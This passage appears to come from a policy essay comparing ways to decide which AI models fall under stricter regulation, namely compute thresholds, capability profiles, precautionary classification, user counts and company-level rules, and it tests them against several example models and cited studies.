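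A regulator could use a model's ability profile to set separate conditions for separate abilities. A cyber rule might apply to any model that scores high on both reasoning and technical knowledge, regardless of its other scores. Someone would still have to choose the scales, the cut-offs and the way to combine them. A profile also describes only what a model can do on the tasks in the test, so it can't replace information about safeguards, the model's tendencies or its users.

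### Classification as a precaution

Developers sometimes put a model in the stricter class before they have proof that it belongs there. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for a model launch. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4.

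This approach reverses the usual burden of proof. A model is left out of the category only if the evidence makes it sufficiently unlikely to belong there, and how unlikely depends on how harmful it would be to leave out a model that does belong. The approach handles broken tests well because a strange or missing result is treated as a reason for caution and doesn't exempt the model.

The rule's weakness is that it relies on the developer's discretion. OpenAI decided both that it could not rule out the "High" level and which safeguards would follow, so its caution led only to burdens it had chosen. A company might be less cautious if the same judgement led to a month's delay or gave a competitor an advantage. No outsider can tell how many models a developer considered borderline and then left out of the higher level.

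A legislature could keep the reversed burden of proof but give the decision to someone else. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of their technology, and that assessors should have no commercial ties to them. In comparing who could assign models to their tiers, Toh and Jain note that developers can classify their own models quickly but nobody checks them, while regulators have authority but are slow and rely on coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body. California has recently passed laws to set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, which could supply such assessors. The original law, SB 53, had no systematic way to verify compliance, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

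### Three difficult cases

DeepSeek-R1, Evo 2 and two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, show how the designs differ in practice. R1 belongs in any class that includes GPT-4o, regardless of its truncated test results. Nobody has established how much Evo 2 would help someone design a pathogen, so a rule against biological misuse should lead to a review by specialists. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they need the same protection against theft, but Mythos 5 needs stricter conditions on who may use it.

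| Design | DeepSeek-R1, with truncated answers | Evo 2 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP or a high composite | Missed | Missed | Both in, presumably | Cheap tests, little delay or discretion |
| The same, with rebuttal and designation | The Commission could add it | Outside the law, not general-purpose | Both in, presumably | Staff time, delay and much discretion |
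| High capability and poor safety results, both required | Missed | Reviewed only if biology counts as a high-risk domain | Mythos 5 in, Fable 5 possibly out | Expensive safety tests for capable models |
| Number of users | Probably in | Out | Fable 5 in, Mythos 5 out | Monthly reports from hundreds of providers |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Missed | Missed | Both in, presumably | Almost no testing |
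| Highest of four axes | Probably Tier 2 | Tier 2 or 3 | Both in Tier 3 | Four assessments, much discretion |
| Developer's precautionary judgement | Depends on DeepSeek | Depends on the Arc Institute | Both treated as dangerous, with different safeguards | No outside check |

No design handles all three cases well. The rules that need the least judgement miss both R1 and Evo 2. The Commission could correct the error for R1 because DeepSeek had published much higher scores, but for an obscure model there might be no such evidence of an error. A capability profile wouldn't change these results, because it would be wrong for R1 if the model's answers were cut off before they finished, and it can't describe Evo 2, which doesn't take the questions as input.

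A rule based on the number of users would probably include R1 because it soon became one of the best-known models in the world, a reason unrelated to its capabilities. The same rule classifies the two Claude models the wrong way round, including the heavily protected version and excluding the one that answers questions about hacking.

A rule that applies only to models with both high capability and poor safety results separates the Claude models correctly if it restricts release. But it is a bad basis for a duty to protect the weights, because that duty should be the same for both models.

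Only the four-axis scheme reliably sends Evo 2 to a closer examination, because it treats biological design separately. However, taking the maximum would put Fable 5 in Tier 3 because of its underlying capability. Only vetted organisations could then use it, and the general public would lose a model that answered most requests safely. Tier 3 would also come too late for Evo 2, because its developers have already published the weights.

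### Compute, evaluations or companies

People who disagree about triggers often agree that every available measure is flawed. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds a clear lack of consensus among researchers. Some favour compute thresholds, some oppose them, and others would use compute only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. Bommasani, who also worked on the California report, suggests studying hybrid thresholds and thresholds for organisations.

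Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute the best first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They think exceeding a compute threshold should lead to notification and closer tests, but should not determine which safeguards a model needs. The test results should inform that choice.

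The value of that arrangement depends on how many dangerous models the filter misses. Suppose that, among the same 100 models, expert review identifies 95% of the dangerous models it examines and clears 95% of the harmless ones. With one test as the filter, the experts review 17 models and find 7.6 of the 10 dangerous ones. With an "either" filter of two independent tests, they review 27 and find 9.1. In both cases, fewer than one harmless model remains in the class. Ten more reviews therefore find 1.5 more dangerous models, which is worthwhile if a review takes weeks and a missed model could do lasting damage.

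Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Her disagreement with Heim and Koessler is partly a factual one about how many dangerous models a compute filter would miss. The misplaced models of 2025 support her view on small and efficient systems. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, most of which a filter at 10^25 FLOP would catch. Expert tests of a random sample of models below the threshold would settle more of this dispute than further arguments about scaling.

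In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) oppose using evaluations as the main trigger, because a test for dangerous capabilities can find only the dangers its designers thought of. They also advocate a global mechanism for pausing the largest training runs, and testing a finished model comes too late to pause its training. They would use evaluations only to adjust the compute threshold. For example, if a new model matched the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model with only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, regulators could lower the threshold accordingly.

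The objection about unknown dangers is sound, but it favours compute thresholds less than the paper implies, because they don't identify unknown dangers either. A compute threshold stops large models and lets small ones through, whether or not they are dangerous. Adjusting the threshold with benchmarks also reintroduces the faults of benchmarks. If testers had judged R1 by its truncated answers, they would have seen no reason to lower the threshold.

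*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying rules to companies, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer works, not from the properties of one model. A company-level rule would cover Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any model that Anthropic uses only internally, without classifying each one separately. But it would miss a dangerous model from a small laboratory and impose duties on a large company whose models were all harmless.

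This dispute is also partly factual. A rule for models fits the danger better if most serious incidents involve a single released model, while a rule for companies fits better if they arise from internal use or from many agents working together. California's November recommendations include a measure aimed at companies. According to Wiblin, the state could cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research, however many models it uses.

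Better data would settle only part of the debate, because the participants also weigh the errors differently. Al Ramiah and colleagues fear a permanent loss of human control, so they would accept stopping many harmless training runs to prevent one disaster. California's legislators were more worried about burdening start-ups and accepted that they might miss a dangerous model from a small company. Röttger and colleagues point out that counting users would cover milder harms that already affect millions of people but could dilute the AI Act's focus on frontier dangers. They leave that trade-off open. Two regulators who agree on the error rates of every test could therefore still choose different rules, with one adopting an "either" rule and the other a "both" rule.
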